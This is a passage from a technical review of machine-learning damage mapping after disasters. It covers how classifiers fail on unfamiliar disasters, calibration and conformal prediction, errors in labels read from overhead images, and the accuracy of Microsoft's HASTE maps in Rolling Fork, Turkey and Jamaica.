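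False alarms rose sharply in a newer test on the tornado in Tuscaloosa, Alabama. *Quantum-Grassmann-Plucker Token Mixing for Deep Learning-Based Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (2026) reports that a conventional network labelled 84.5% of intact buildings correctly on familiar disasters but only 56.7% in Tuscaloosa. It labelled about a third of the intact buildings there "minor damage". False alarms therefore rose from 155 to 433 per thousand intact buildings, more than many teams could check. The best alternative design labelled only 68.3% of Tuscaloosa's intact buildings correctly.

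*BRIGHT* covers 14 disasters and pairs an ordinary image from before each one with a radar image from after it, since radar works through cloud and at night. It tests networks on each disaster in turn after training them on the others. For the network that did best in this test, mean intersection over union (the overlap between predicted and true areas, averaged over the classes) fell from 51.4% to 39.4%. This understates the loss on buildings, because one of the four classes is background, which is easy to identify. If the overlap for background stayed near 97%, the average for the three building classes fell from about 36% to 20%.

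Labelling one image pair from the new disaster for training and another for validation brought the score back up to 43.2%. Methods that adapt a network to the new images without labels helped much less. Of the five that BRIGHT tested, the best raised a different network's score by 0.7 points and the worst lowered it by 2.4.

### The 2026 BRIGHT Challenge

*Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 46 teams mapped two disasters absent from the training data, a wildfire in California and a hurricane in Jamaica. Teams had first competed on hidden images from familiar disasters. The leader of that round scored 0.513 but only 0.069 on the new disasters, where the best team scored 0.182. The rank correlation between the two rounds was 0.35, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. As in the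 Ahr valley and Lahaina, results on familiar disasters were a poor guide to choosing a classifier for a new one.

Mean average precision requires accurate outlines as well as correct labels, and it ranks predictions from most to least confident. A team can lose points through poor outlines, wrong labels or confidence scores that rank wrong labels above correct ones, so a score of 0.069 does not mean that 7% of the labels were right.

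The mix of damage had also changed. In the California images, 4,729 of 7,321 buildings were destroyed, while destroyed buildings make up about 6.5% of the building pixels in the original BRIGHT data. The winning team's system first identified the hazard. For wildfires, it then lowered the threshold for "destroyed" and raised the one for "damaged", which is a rough version of the correction for houses A to C.

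The runner-up had expected this drop, having seen its score fall from 0.267 to 0.148 when it held out whole disasters during development. Any team can run this check before a disaster happens, and could use the same held-out images to test its flags.

### Confidence far from the training data

A network can assign a wrong label on an unfamiliar image with near certainty because of how it computes probabilities. With two classes, the softmax depends only on the difference d between the raw numbers for "damaged" and "intact":

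p(damaged) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−d))

The last layer of the network computes d as a weighted sum of the image features. If one feature measures rubble-like texture and d equals its value, a house with loose bricks in the garden and a texture value of 1 has a damage probability of 0.73. An intact house in another country, with a stony yard and a texture value of 5, has a damage probability of 0.99.

Perhaps no training building had a texture value above 2. The formula still extends the trend from the training buildings to higher values, where nobody has checked whether more texture means more damage.

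Earlier layers can add to the effect. Many networks are built from units whose output is either zero or proportional to their input. As an image moves far enough from the training data in one direction, the network's raw score therefore changes in a straight line, and unless that line is flat, the probability approaches 0 or 1. Pixel values have a maximum, so real images can't get infinitely far away, but a new sensor or landscape can still push features well beyond their usual range.

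Unfamiliar images do not always produce high confidence. If snow changes only features with no weight in the last layer, d stays the same. If it lowers the texture value, d may move towards zero, making the network less confident. We cannot tell from the probability alone which has happened.

Temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence, divides all raw numbers by a constant. Dividing by 2 lowers the probabilities in the example from 0.73 and 0.99 to 0.62 and 0.92. This may improve calibration, but with two classes it leaves the order of the buildings unchanged, so an analyst with time to check 200 buildings would still check the same ones.

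An ensemble would reveal the mistake only if its networks had learned different patterns. If rubble was a sign of damage in all the training disasters, the networks have probably all learned to rely on texture.

### Measuring distance from the training data

Feature-distance detectors ignore the probability and measure how unusual a building is. A typical one works like this:

1. Run the training buildings through the network and store their features, usually the numbers that enter the last layer.
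2. For each damage class, compute the average and the spread of every feature.
3. For a new building, measure the distance to the nearest class average, counted in units of spread.
4. Flag the building if the distance exceeds a threshold, for example one that only 5% of familiar buildings exceed.

If the features vary independently, the distance is

distance = √ sum over features of ((value − class average) ÷ standard deviation)²

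The full version, called the Mahalanobis distance, also accounts for correlations between features. Another kind of detector uses the distance to the nearest few training buildings.

Dividing by the spread can change which building counts as further from the nearest class. Suppose roof brightness in that class averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and edge density averages 20 with a standard deviation of 2. A building with values of 70 and 30 is two standard deviations away in brightness and five in edge density, so its distance is √(2² + 5²) ≈ 5.4. A building with values of 80 and 20 has a distance of only 3, although its raw values are further from the averages.

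A large distance shows that an image is unfamiliar, which is different from showing that its label is wrong:

| | Right label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar image | An intact house in an intact street | A roof covered in brown mud, labelled "no damage" because many training roofs were brown |
| Unfamiliar image | A heap of rubble from a kind of brick absent from the training data, labelled "destroyed" | An intact house in a stony yard, labelled "destroyed" |

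The detector flags both unfamiliar buildings and neither of the familiar ones. It would probably also miss many of the damaged houses that stand among intact ones in İslahiye, if the houses and streets resemble those in the training data.

After a disaster in a new region, nearly every building may exceed the threshold. If 300 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and the detector flags 900 buildings, including 280 of those with wrong labels, then 31% of the flagged labels are wrong, compared with 30% overall. Checking flagged buildings is hardly better than checking at random. Large distances across the whole map may still be a useful sign that the team should label some local buildings before relying on it.

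Adapting a network to the new images can remove even this warning. Many adaptation methods train the network until the features from the new disaster are distributed like those from past ones. Wang and colleagues point out that this can bring the features of damaged and intact buildings closer together. The detector might then flag none of the new buildings as unfamiliar, even as the network's damage labels became less accurate.

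### Does uncertainty still rank the errors?

F1 scores and intersection over union don't show whether a team could still find the errors by checking the least certain buildings. An invented classifier in an unfamiliar disaster shows what else to measure:

| Probability given to the label | Labels | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 420 | 180 |
| 65% | 400 | 220 | 180 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated probability and actual accuracy, weighted by the number of labels. The gap is 25 points in the first row and 10 in the second, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 10 = 19 points.

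Less certain labels are still wrong more often, but the ranking's AUROC is only 58% (counting ties as half), compared with 50% for guessing. If analysts check 200 of the less certain labels, they find about 90 errors, compared with 72 if they choose at random from the whole map. About 34% of the unchecked labels are still wrong. Even a perfect ranking would leave 160 errors among the 800 unchecked labels, or 20%, because the map contains more errors than the analysts have time to check.

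Half of the errors in the example are confident errors. *DamageArbiter* distinguishes these from errors made where the classes are hard to separate. A study on a held-out disaster should report the number of confident errors as well as the risk-coverage curve.

Evidence from damage mapping is mixed. FADS-Fusion's results on floods were uneven, and the runner-up in the BRIGHT Challenge found that raising the confidence threshold for "damaged" buildings removed truly damaged ones so quickly that no single threshold worked well. This happened in ordinary validation, so the results on a new disaster could be worse.

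The Challenge also offers some indirect evidence that a network's most confident predictions for new disasters are mostly correct. The winning team kept these predictions, discarded those that did not fit the hazard, and trained the network on the rest as if they were correct. This retraining and a new way of merging overlapping outlines together raised the team's score from 0.110 to 0.182. If most of the confident predictions had been wrong, retraining would probably have made the map worse. But the filter and the merging may account for much of the gain. In the original BRIGHT tests, the adaptation method that lost 2.4 points also trained on the network's own predictions.

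Outside damage mapping, tests by Jaeger and colleagues on degraded photographs suggest that changing the uncertainty method would not solve the problem. However, the area under the risk-coverage curve also reflects the extra errors models make on degraded photographs, so it does not show how much the ranking of predictions by uncertainty worsened.

Chen and colleagues have released the Challenge's data, labels and winning systems. Every submission included a confidence score for each building, so researchers could draw risk-coverage curves for both new disasters without training another network.

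### Sets of labels with a guarantee

Besides setting the threshold for a range of damage, conformal prediction can replace the single label with a set of labels, which contains the true one at a chosen rate. It works with any classifier, even an overconfident one. With 99 labelled buildings and a target of 90%, the steps are:

1. Set aside 99 buildings that the network has not trained on. These are the calibration buildings.
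2. Give each a score of 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to its true label. A high score means that the network considered the truth unlikely.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off, because (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90.
4. For each new building, include every label whose own score, 1 minus its probability, is no higher than the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.85, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 15%. If a house has a 70% probability of "no damage", 20% of "minor damage", 6% of "major damage" and 4% of "destroyed", its set contains "no damage" and "minor damage".

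If the new building and the 99 calibration buildings come from the same disaster, and the calibration buildings were chosen at random from these 100, the new building's score for its true label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when the scores are ranked (ignoring ties). It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and whenever it is, the set contains the true label. This guarantee holds even if the network's probabilities are wrong, but poor probabilities lead to larger sets.

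The 90% is an average over many possible choices of calibration buildings. With 99 of them, the actual rate typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. With nine, the smallest number that works for this target, it typically differs by about nine points.

The guarantee is also an average over all buildings. In a town with 750 intact and 250 damaged buildings, the sets could contain the true class for 735 intact buildings but only 165 damaged ones. That meets a 90% guarantee overall, but the sets miss the true class for about a third of the damaged buildings. Using a separate cut-off for each damage class avoids this, but requires enough calibration buildings in every class. If 5% of buildings are destroyed, finding 99 of them by random sampling means labelling about 2,000 buildings.

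Sets with several labels could flag buildings for which the network's prediction is uncertain. But a collapsed house would still get the single label "no damage" if the network gave that label a probability of 98%. A network that always returned all four labels would meet any target but be useless to a rescue team. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) therefore combines conformal sets with the option of giving no answer. It uses one threshold to choose which cases to answer and another to choose which labels go into the set, aiming to keep the sets small while meeting both targets. For a damage map, the unanswered buildings would go to an analyst.

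### Calibration buildings from older disasters

The counting argument fails if the 99 calibration buildings come from past disasters. If the network recognises damage less well in the new disaster, true labels get lower probabilities and hence higher scores. The new building then tends to rank near the top of the 100 places instead of being equally likely to take any of them. If only 70% of buildings in the new disaster score below the old cut-off of 0.85, the sets contain the true label for about 700 of 1,000 buildings, while the team expects 900. Using 10,000 calibration buildings from past disasters instead of 99 would not fix this, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the cut-off for those disasters.

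Separate cut-offs for each class protect against changes in how common each class is. The cut-off for "destroyed" depends only on the destroyed buildings in the calibration data, so it remains valid if a new disaster has many more destroyed buildings, provided they look similar. It fails if they look different, for example if the buildings in the calibration data burned and those in the new disaster are under mud.

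Labelling 99 random buildings from the new disaster restores the guarantee for the rest of that map, but it doesn't improve the network. The 90th smallest score might now be 0.97, so every label with a probability of at least 3% enters the set. The house in the example then gets all four labels. This set reflects the network's uncertainty, but the rescue team still needs an analyst to look at the house. To get smaller sets, the team has to improve the network, for instance by training it on local labels other than those 99 or, as Robinson and colleagues do, by training a new one for each event.

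The choice of buildings to label matters as much as their number. Training images in the Challenge data contain about 80 buildings on average, but labelling a single image would cover only one neighbourhood, which may have burned completely or not at all. The 50 damaged buildings that Wang and colleagues label in each fire are useful for training, but they can't be used to set a cut-off for a whole town, because that also requires intact buildings. Calibration requires buildings chosen at random from across the map and kept separate from those used for training.

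Labelling 99 buildings would take under three minutes at the median pace of the annotators Manzini and colleagues studied. Valentijn and colleagues estimate that one person can carefully assess fewer than 100 buildings per hour, so the same task would take at least an hour. The guarantee applies to the analyst's labels. If a building has collapsed inside but its roof looks intact from above, the analyst will probably label it "no damage", and a conformal set that contains that label will count as correct.

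## Damage that overhead images do not show

Overhead images may not show a cracked wall, a ground floor that has collapsed under an intact roof, or water in the living room. Robinson and colleagues warn that HASTE's maps do not count such interior damage. Most damage classifiers have the same limitation because they learn from labels that people assigned by looking at these images.

A classifier trained this way estimates how likely an analyst would be to label a building damaged. A rescue team needs to know how likely the building is to be damaged. For any given image,

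p(damaged) = p(labelled damaged) × p(damaged if labelled damaged) + p(labelled intact) × p(damaged if labelled intact)

Suppose analysts are always right when they label a house damaged, but one in ten of the houses they label intact has damage inside. If a classifier trained on their labels correctly estimates a 2% chance that they would label a house damaged, the real probability of damage is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.10, or about 12%. Monte Carlo dropout, Bayesian weights and ensembles can't correct this ten-point error, because the training data contain no information about how many houses labeled intact have damage inside.

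### Health facilities after the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey

Measuring that missing share requires records that don't come from images. Ramachandran, Yadav and Schroeder (2025), in *Implementation of remote-sensing models to identify post-disaster health facility damage*, had such records for a few buildings. They looked up 492 health facilities in Antakya, Kahramanmaraş and İskenderun on two damage maps of the February 2023 earthquakes, one from Microsoft and its partners and one from Google Research and the World Food Programme. On Microsoft's map, a building counted as damaged if more than 40% of its footprint was marked as damaged. Google's map came with a cut-off for each city.

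The researchers could not determine the true state of the 454 pharmacies, so they measured accuracy using only the 25 hospitals and 13 dialysis centres. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

| | Hospitals | Dialysis centres | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the reference | Two reviewers of satellite images | Turkish Nephrological Institute | – |
| Damaged | 3 | 4 | 7 |
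| Damaged and found by Microsoft's map | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Damaged and found by Google's map | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Intact | 22 | 9 | 31 |
| Intact but damaged on Microsoft's map | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Intact but damaged on Google's map | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Microsoft's map therefore had a sensitivity of 43% (three of seven) and a specificity of 94% (29 of 31). Robinson and colleagues cite these figures as a validation against ground truth, but only the dialysis centres had records from the ground. The reference data for the hospitals also came from satellite images.

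Microsoft's map found every damaged hospital and none of the damaged dialysis centres. The map may have missed damage that is not visible from above, but seven buildings are far too few to establish that. Ramachandran and colleagues suggest another explanation, that hospitals are larger and stand further from their neighbours.

They also examined satellite images of 50 facilities to see what had gone wrong. In 11 cases at least one map had the damage wrong, most commonly for buildings that looked completely flattened from above (six cases). Microsoft's method contributes to this error because it doesn't count rubble that falls outside a building's footprint. In 13 cases, Microsoft's footprints had also merged several small buildings into one. If a collapsed clinic fills 30% of a merged footprint and the rest is intact, the whole footprint stays below the 40% threshold.

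The reviewers were also looking at satellite images, however, so they could hardly have found hidden damage. The study shows that the maps missed many damaged facilities, but not how many they missed because the damage was invisible from overhead.

### What the misses mean for a hundred facilities

The table shows a hypothetical case in which 20 of 100 facilities are damaged and Microsoft's map performs as it did in Turkey. The middle column gives the result for single buildings. For the last column, Ramachandran and colleagues divided the cities into cells about 400 metres across and computed the share of damaged buildings in each. They then counted a facility as damaged if its cell was in the quarter with the highest shares.

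| | Single buildings | Whole cells |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 43% | 71% |
| Specificity | 94% | 87% |
| Damaged facilities missed | 11 | 6 |
| Intact facilities marked damaged | 5 | 10 |
| Share of facilities marked intact that are damaged | 13% | 8% |

A coordinator who sends patients to a facility marked intact on the building-level map would have about a one-in-eight chance of choosing a damaged one. This estimate is very rough because the study included only seven damaged facilities. The 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from 10% to 82%, so the map might miss from 4 to 18 of the 20.

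Among the 38 facilities in Turkey, switching to cells found two more damaged ones and added two false alarms. Part of the gain comes from marking more facilities as damaged, nine instead of five. Cells also add information about the surrounding buildings. A dialysis centre with an intact roof can be marked as damaged because the buildings around it have collapsed, which is reasonable evidence when damage to the centre itself isn't visible. The same reliance on neighbours causes errors in a classifier that is meant to judge each building separately.

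The two maps agreed with each other only moderately. Ramachandran and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Microsoft's map marked 51 of the 492 facilities as damaged and Google's marked 21. If those marks were placed at random, the maps would agree on about 86% of facilities, because most would be intact on both. The reported kappa of 0.32 implies that they agreed on about 91%. At that level of agreement, only 13 facilities were marked as damaged on both maps, while 38 were marked only on Microsoft's and 8 only on Google's. With whole cells, kappa rose to 0.38.

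A team might flag facilities where the two maps differ. At the dialysis centres, this would have identified one of the four damaged buildings. Both maps showed the other three as intact.

### The same buildings from a drone and a satellite

Labelling the images can introduce errors before any network is trained. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) compared labels for 15,814 buildings that both drones and satellites photographed after Hurricanes Ian, Michael and Harvey. Both sets of labels used the four damage levels of xBD and the same building footprints, and nobody who labelled the satellite images saw the drone images or their labels.

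The drone and satellite labels differed for at least 29% of the buildings. Satellites had photographed each building about twice on average, so the figure depends on which satellite view is compared with the drone label. It is 29% if a matching view is chosen whenever there is one, 32% if the view closest in time to the drone flight is chosen, and 36% if a mismatching view is chosen whenever there is one.

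Where the satellite and drone labels disagreed, the satellite labels usually showed less damage. "No damage" was about a fifth more common among the satellite labels than among the drone labels. Manzini and colleagues report that satellite labels under-report major damage by 120% to 133%, which makes sense only as a percentage of the satellite count. On that reading, the drone labels include about 2.2 to 2.3 times as many buildings with major damage. Only the counts for "destroyed" were similar, differing by 3% to 5%. Missing roof elements or a partly collapsed wall are apparently much easier to overlook in a satellite image than a destroyed house.

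Resolution is the obvious explanation. A drone pixel covered 2 to 5 centimetres of ground and a satellite pixel 30 to 64. A roof tile 30 centimetres across fills a hundred drone pixels at 3 centimetres each, but at most one satellite pixel. A similar gap had already appeared after the 2010 earthquake in Haiti. Analysts counted only about a quarter as many severely damaged buildings in satellite images as in aerial images with 15-centimetre pixels, according to *2010 Haiti Earthquake*, a report from GFDRR, a disaster-risk facility run by the World Bank.

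Some of the 29% may instead come from people reading similar images differently. Manzini and colleagues argue against this because two satellite views of the same building got different labels in only 7.4% of 16,261 pairs. But a committee had reviewed all the satellite views of a building side by side, which would tend to make their labels match. In their later study of the same dataset, a committee changed 21% of the satellite labels it reviewed, compared with 14% for crewed aircraft and 7% for drones. Most of the changed labels were ones the first reviewer had left alone.

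However, random mistakes don't explain why the satellite labels show too little damage. Where most buildings are intact, random mistakes would cause more intact buildings to be labeled damaged than damaged buildings to be labeled intact, so the labels should overstate the damage.

The drone labels can be wrong too. The audit included no ground inspections, and Manzini and colleagues note that flooding and storm surge may cause damage that appears in neither set of images. Drone images can also lead people to overestimate damage. After Hurricane Laura, officials in Lake Charles, Louisiana, relied on them instead of visiting houses, and the resulting mistakes led to the demolition of houses that could have been repaired. The agencies involved then stopped using remote inspections.

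### References made from images

A classifier's test scores, like its training labels, do not account for damage that the images do not show. The experts who checked a 4% sample of the xBD labels relied on the same images as the original annotators, so both groups would label a house with a flooded ground floor and a dry roof "no damage".

Some datasets also remove doubts that the original annotators recorded. *BRIGHT* changed "possibly damaged" labels to "intact" unless clear structural damage was found. This keeps doubtful buildings out of the "damaged" class, but a network trained on these labels learns to treat them like any other intact building. Cioppa and colleagues add that annotators sometimes overlook parts of an area for lack of time, and that slanted views can lead to damage being assigned to the wrong building.

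*Assessing the Benefits of Combining Advanced Deep Learning Techniques* (2026) merges minor and major damage in a set of drone images because the two are hard to tell apart from the air. This removes one common disagreement between labels, but not the most important one here, which is whether a building is damaged at all. In the hurricane audit, buildings with minor damage in the drone labels were more often "no damage" than "minor damage" in the satellite labels.

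A finished damage map can be used as the reference for checking another. *Evaluating Urban Building Damage of 2023 Kahramanmaras, Turkey Earthquake Sequence*, a radar study, used Microsoft's map for verification and reported finding 65 of the 97 buildings marked as damaged on that map in four areas. If the radar had detected a damaged building that Microsoft's map had missed, this comparison would have counted it as a false alarm.

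Damage maps are rarely checked in the field, but the results are not always poor. After a tornado in Rolling Fork, Mississippi, a forerunner of HASTE reached a precision of 86% and a recall of 80% against damage recorded on the ground. Tornadoes tear off roofs, so overhead images probably show tornado damage better than flood or earthquake damage. The records were also matched to buildings loosely, with each record applying to any building within 20 metres.

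### What a low uncertainty means

Suppose a classifier gives each of 1,000 houses in a flooded town a 95% probability of "no damage". Analysts looking at the same images label 950 of them intact. Inspectors then visit every house, confirm the damage to the other 50, and find water damage in 150 of the 950.

| Reference | Right labels | Wrong labels | Gap to the stated 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels read from images | 950 | 50 | none |
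| Inspections on the ground | 800 | 200 | 15 points |

The classifier is perfectly calibrated against the analysts' labels but badly overconfident about the actual condition of the houses. Anyone who drew its risk-coverage curve from those labels would count the 150 flooded houses as correct predictions. Lowering the threshold for flagging wouldn't help much, because in the images these houses look just like the 800 that are dry inside. Even if the system flagged one, an analyst who checked the same image would see an intact roof and confirm the wrong label.

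A low uncertainty may mean only that the classifier gives a building the same label as the people who labelled its training images would have given it. To find hidden damage, a team needs a source of information other than the classifier, such as a map of flood depth, to choose which houses to check, and someone who can visit those houses or photograph them from the side.

Wrong reference labels can also make a classifier look worse than it is. If it correctly labels a house "major damage" with 98% probability but the annotator missed the damage, the correct label is counted as a confident error. Some of the confident errors in studies on xBD may be correct labels like this, and only better images or a site visit could distinguish them from real errors.

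Manzini and colleagues recommend calibrating classifiers to the disagreement between views, so that a system trained on satellite images gives a range of labels where a drone image might well show different damage. They also recommend telling decision-makers how much labels from overhead images may differ from inspections. They note that even a classifier that matched every satellite label could disagree with 29% of the labels from another source.

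### Labels from several people

One reply to all this is that a network can learn doubt if its training labels contain doubt, which is the idea behind the drone network that Cheng and colleagues trained on a crowd's damage scores. If two of five analysts label a house damaged, its soft label is 40% damaged and 60% intact, and training minimises

loss = − sum over classes of (share of analysts) × ln(probability from the network)

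For this house, the loss is lowest when the network gives damage a probability of 40%, which would make the house a clear candidate for flagging. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) goes further and collects probabilities from each person. An analyst who thinks a house is probably intact but knows that the river rose two metres could then enter a 70% probability that it is intact, instead of choosing between "intact" and "damaged".

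The argument for soft labels is general, and most of the evidence for it comes from outside disaster mapping. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that where experts persistently disagree, the spread of their labels is the ground truth. That is plausible for a question such as whether a message is polite, which has no answer apart from people's judgements, but whether a ground floor has collapsed does not depend on what analysts think. Cheng and colleagues did not show that their network's uncertainty matched the state of the buildings.

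Soft labels help only where the labellers disagree. If the roof looks intact, all five analysts will probably choose "no damage", and the soft label will assign 100% to that class. Older methods for combining labels could make this worse. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) describes models that estimate the true label together with each labeller's reliability. These models base reliability largely on agreement with others, so the one analyst who rightly suspects hidden damage may be rated the least reliable of the five.

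### Labels from the field

A network trained on field inspections can learn about damage that analysts didn't see in images. Manzini and colleagues list eleven datasets of aerial and satellite images for damage assessment, all labeled from images, and explain that agencies often can't share inspection records for privacy reasons. Some datasets outside that list do include field data. For example, *Learning from Multimodal and Multitemporal Earth Observation Data for Building Damage Mapping* (2020) used field surveys for the 2007 Pisco earthquake, the 2011 Tohoku tsunami and the 2016 Kumamoto earthquake. It used labels read from images for four other earthquakes, so the same class name may mean different things in different parts of the data.

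In the flooded town, 150 of the 950 houses with intact-looking roofs had water damage. A network trained on the inspectors' labels would learn to give such houses a damage probability of about 16% instead of almost zero. A planner could add up these probabilities and expect about 150 more damaged homes than the image-based map shows. A rescue team would gain less, because the network would give all 950 houses nearly the same probability and couldn't rank the damaged ones above the dry ones unless the images contained some further clue, such as mud on the doorstep or a shadow one storey too short. The remaining uncertainty is aleatoric, so more field labels of the same kind would only make the 16% estimate more precise.

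In *Damage-TriageFormer* (2026), annotators label only the type of damage visible in the image, such as partial roof damage or total structural collapse. Each type has a recommended follow-up, ranging from a lower-priority field visit to an inspection by a structural engineer. A coordinator who sees the label "partial roof damage" can tell that the condition of the walls is still unknown. But a building with no visible damage would be visited only if there were some other reason to check it.

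## A damage-mapping service in use, 2023 to 2026

Microsoft's AI for Good Research Lab has mapped damage after 31 disasters since early 2023 with HASTE and its predecessors. The descriptions of these responses and most of the accuracy figures come from Robinson and colleagues, who built the platform. HASTE gives users a damage fraction for each building, an "unknown" mark where cloud hides a building, and a 95% interval for the total number of damaged buildings. It does not use Monte Carlo dropout, Bayesian weights or ensembles.

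The service can produce a map within hours. After the 2023 fire in Lahaina, satellite images became available at 9 am Pacific time and the lab delivered a map by 1 pm. Weather causes much of the delay in other responses. Fortune (2025) reports that after the Myanmar earthquake of March 2025, the team had to wait for clouds to move and then for another satellite to pass.

### One model for each scene

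HASTE trains a new network for each scene, meaning the images from one satellite pass. The labelled patches therefore show the same local building types and hazard as the buildings on the map, imaged by the same sensor from the same angle. A network trained on past disasters may classify a stony yard as rubble, but with HASTE the analyst can label the yard as background and retrain the network. One round of labelling, training and review takes one to two hours.

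Few labels are needed. Robinson, Fobi Nsutezo and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid building damage assessment workflow*, drew 153 examples on an image of Rolling Fork after the tornado and mapped 1,347 buildings from them. HASTE also lets an analyst draw a coarse outline around a large area with no damage. Training then minimises

loss = average cross-entropy over the labelled pixels + average damage probability over the pixels in the undamaged area

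Cross-entropy is low when the network gives the correct class a high probability. The other term penalises false alarms in the undamaged area. It may also make the network less likely to recognise damage in houses that resemble the ones there, and Robinson and colleagues don't report whether it lowers recall.

HASTE's faster method takes its image features from a pretrained network that stays fixed. It fits only a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a damage probability. The analyst labels buildings in the scene to train the regression, and fitting can start after three labels. In tests on xBD, Robinson and colleagues fitted one such model per disaster, using only post-disaster images. They measured AUROC, here the chance that a damaged building gets a higher damage score than an intact one. With 1% of the labels, a few dozen buildings per disaster, the best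 features gave an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.77 for an ordinary network trained on the same share. With 10%, they reached 0.91, compared with 0.88 for the ordinary network trained on every label. HASTE's default features did worse, at 0.70 with 1% of the labels and 0.80 with 10%. Because these AUROCs compare damaged buildings with intact ones, they don't show how well the scores pick out wrong labels.

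Local training only partly solves the problem of unfamiliar images. If an analyst labels buildings in the old town, the network may still have no examples of the metal roofs by the harbour. The network also learns any mistakes the analyst makes in reading the image.

### A damage fraction of exactly zero

The Rolling Fork study used the damage fraction as the likelihood that a building was damaged, although the fraction is not a probability. Robinson and colleagues checked the map against 250 random buildings that they labelled by eye, counting a building as damaged on the map if its fraction was above zero. Precision was 96% and recall was 74%.

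About a quarter of the visibly damaged buildings thus had no pixels classed as damaged. Their damaged fraction was zero, as it was for most intact buildings, so no threshold could have separated them from those buildings. An analyst who checked only buildings with intermediate fractions would have missed them all.

The American Red Cross also inspected buildings in the town. Against its records, the map had a precision of 86.2% and a recall of 80.1% when "major damage" and "destroyed" both counted as damaged. When only "destroyed" counted, precision was 84% and recall 90%. We can work out from these figures how the map did on major damage alone. For every 1,000 buildings that the map marked as damaged:

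- 840 were destroyed and 22 had major damage.
- The town had about 933 destroyed buildings (840 ÷ 0.90).
- It had about 1,076 with either level of damage (862 ÷ 0.801), which leaves 143 with major damage.

The map found 22 of those 143, or about 15%. The figure is rough because of rounding and loosely matched addresses, but it fits the comparison of drone and satellite labels after three hurricanes, in which satellite labels missed major damage far more often than they missed destruction.

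### An interval for the total

HASTE lets an analyst draw a validation sample and label those buildings by eye. From the sample it computes precision and recall, and it estimates how many buildings in the whole scene are damaged, with a 95% interval. Robinson and colleagues mention a "finite-population correction" but print no formula. The usual one for a simple random sample is

margin = 1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) ÷ n × (N − n) ÷ (N − 1) )

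where p is the share of damaged buildings in the sample, n the number of buildings in the sample and N the number in the scene. The correction is the factor (N − n) ÷ (N − 1). It falls to zero when the analyst has labelled every building and has nothing left to estimate.

Suppose an analyst samples 400 of 50,000 buildings and finds 30% damaged:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.000525 × 0.992) ≈ 0.045

The share damaged then lies between about 25.5% and 34.5%, or 12,800 to 17,200 buildings. The correction makes almost no difference here, but in a town of 1,000 buildings it would narrow the range from the same sample from 255 to 345 damaged buildings to 265 to 335.

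This interval describes the total and doesn't show which labels are wrong. It is calculated entirely from the analyst's sample, without using the map, so it would still be 12,800 to 17,200 if someone shuffled all the damage labels among the 50,000 buildings. A planner who needs to know how many families have lost a roof can use it, but it can't help a rescue team choose between two streets.

A map with good labels could narrow the interval, because the analyst would estimate only the difference between the map's count and the true count. If the map and the analyst disagree on 10% of the sampled buildings, split evenly between false alarms and misses, the margin falls from about 2,200 buildings to about 1,500.

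The sample would also be enough to test a flag for uncertain labels. An analyst could sort the 400 buildings by how close their damage fraction is to the threshold, and count how many of the wrong labels are among the closest. HASTE's reports include a precision-recall curve, which shows how well the fraction separates damaged from intact buildings, but Robinson and colleagues don't describe a risk-coverage curve.

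The interval also does not account for the analyst's mistakes. Over many samples, about 95% of such intervals would contain the count the analyst would get by labelling every building from the same image. If one in ten of the houses that look intact has water damage inside, the true total in the example is 18,500, which is outside the interval.

### Jamaica under cloud

Hurricane Melissa reached Jamaica on 28 October 2025. Microsoft AI for Good Lab issued its data on 31 October, according to the catalogue entry, *Hurricane Melissa* (2025). The lab mapped four areas, two of them from satellite images, and trained the networks to recognise cloud as a separate class.

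| | Black River | Montego Bay |
|---|---|---|
| Building footprints | 110,000 | 61,000 |
| Under cloud | 65,000 (59%) | 17,000 (28%) |
| Recall in the validation sample | 96% | 86% |
| Precision in the validation sample | 82% | 71% |
| Estimated damaged buildings over 50 square metres | 31,000 | 18,000 |
| 95% interval | 26,000 to 37,000 | 15,000 to 20,000 |
| Share of assessed buildings | 62% | 49% |

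If precision and recall in the samples hold across each area, the published figures can be used to estimate how many labels are wrong, but not to find them. In Black River, the map found about 29,800 of the 31,000 damaged buildings and missed 1,200. A precision of 82% means that it marked about 36,300 buildings as damaged, so 6,500 were false alarms. The total is about 7,700 wrong labels, or 15% of the assessed buildings. The same calculation for Montego Bay gives about 8,800, or 24%.

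The samples were probably small. If the lab used the formula above, the widths of the intervals correspond to samples of about 75 buildings in Black River and about 200 in Montego Bay. About 46 of the 75 buildings would have been damaged, so a recall of 96% would mean that the map missed two of them. The true recall could then be from about 85% to 99%.

Cloud adds far more uncertainty than sampling does. The sampling interval for Black River is 11,000 buildings wide, while the number of damaged buildings under the cloud could be anything up to 65,000. If cloud hid buildings at random, about 62% of the hidden buildings would be damaged. But cloud may sit over the hills, where the houses and the wind differ from those on the coast.

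The Black River figures are also slightly inconsistent. If 31,000 buildings are 62% of those assessed, the lab assessed 50,000, but only 45,000 were free of cloud, and some of these must have been too small to count. The estimate may include some buildings under cloud. In the week after the storm, Direct Relief (2025), a medical aid organisation, took a figure from the lab's application that put the damage at about 76% of structures in the Black River area. It called this figure hard to confirm because it included areas under cloud. The figure is above the later interval of 52% to 74%.

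Direct Relief also used the map to look for damaged hospitals and clinics. It told readers that overall damage was probably higher than reported because the application considers visible roof damage. That is a sensible reading, but precision in the validation samples suggests that the map overstated the visible damage. The Black River map marked 36,300 buildings as damaged, compared with an estimated 31,000.

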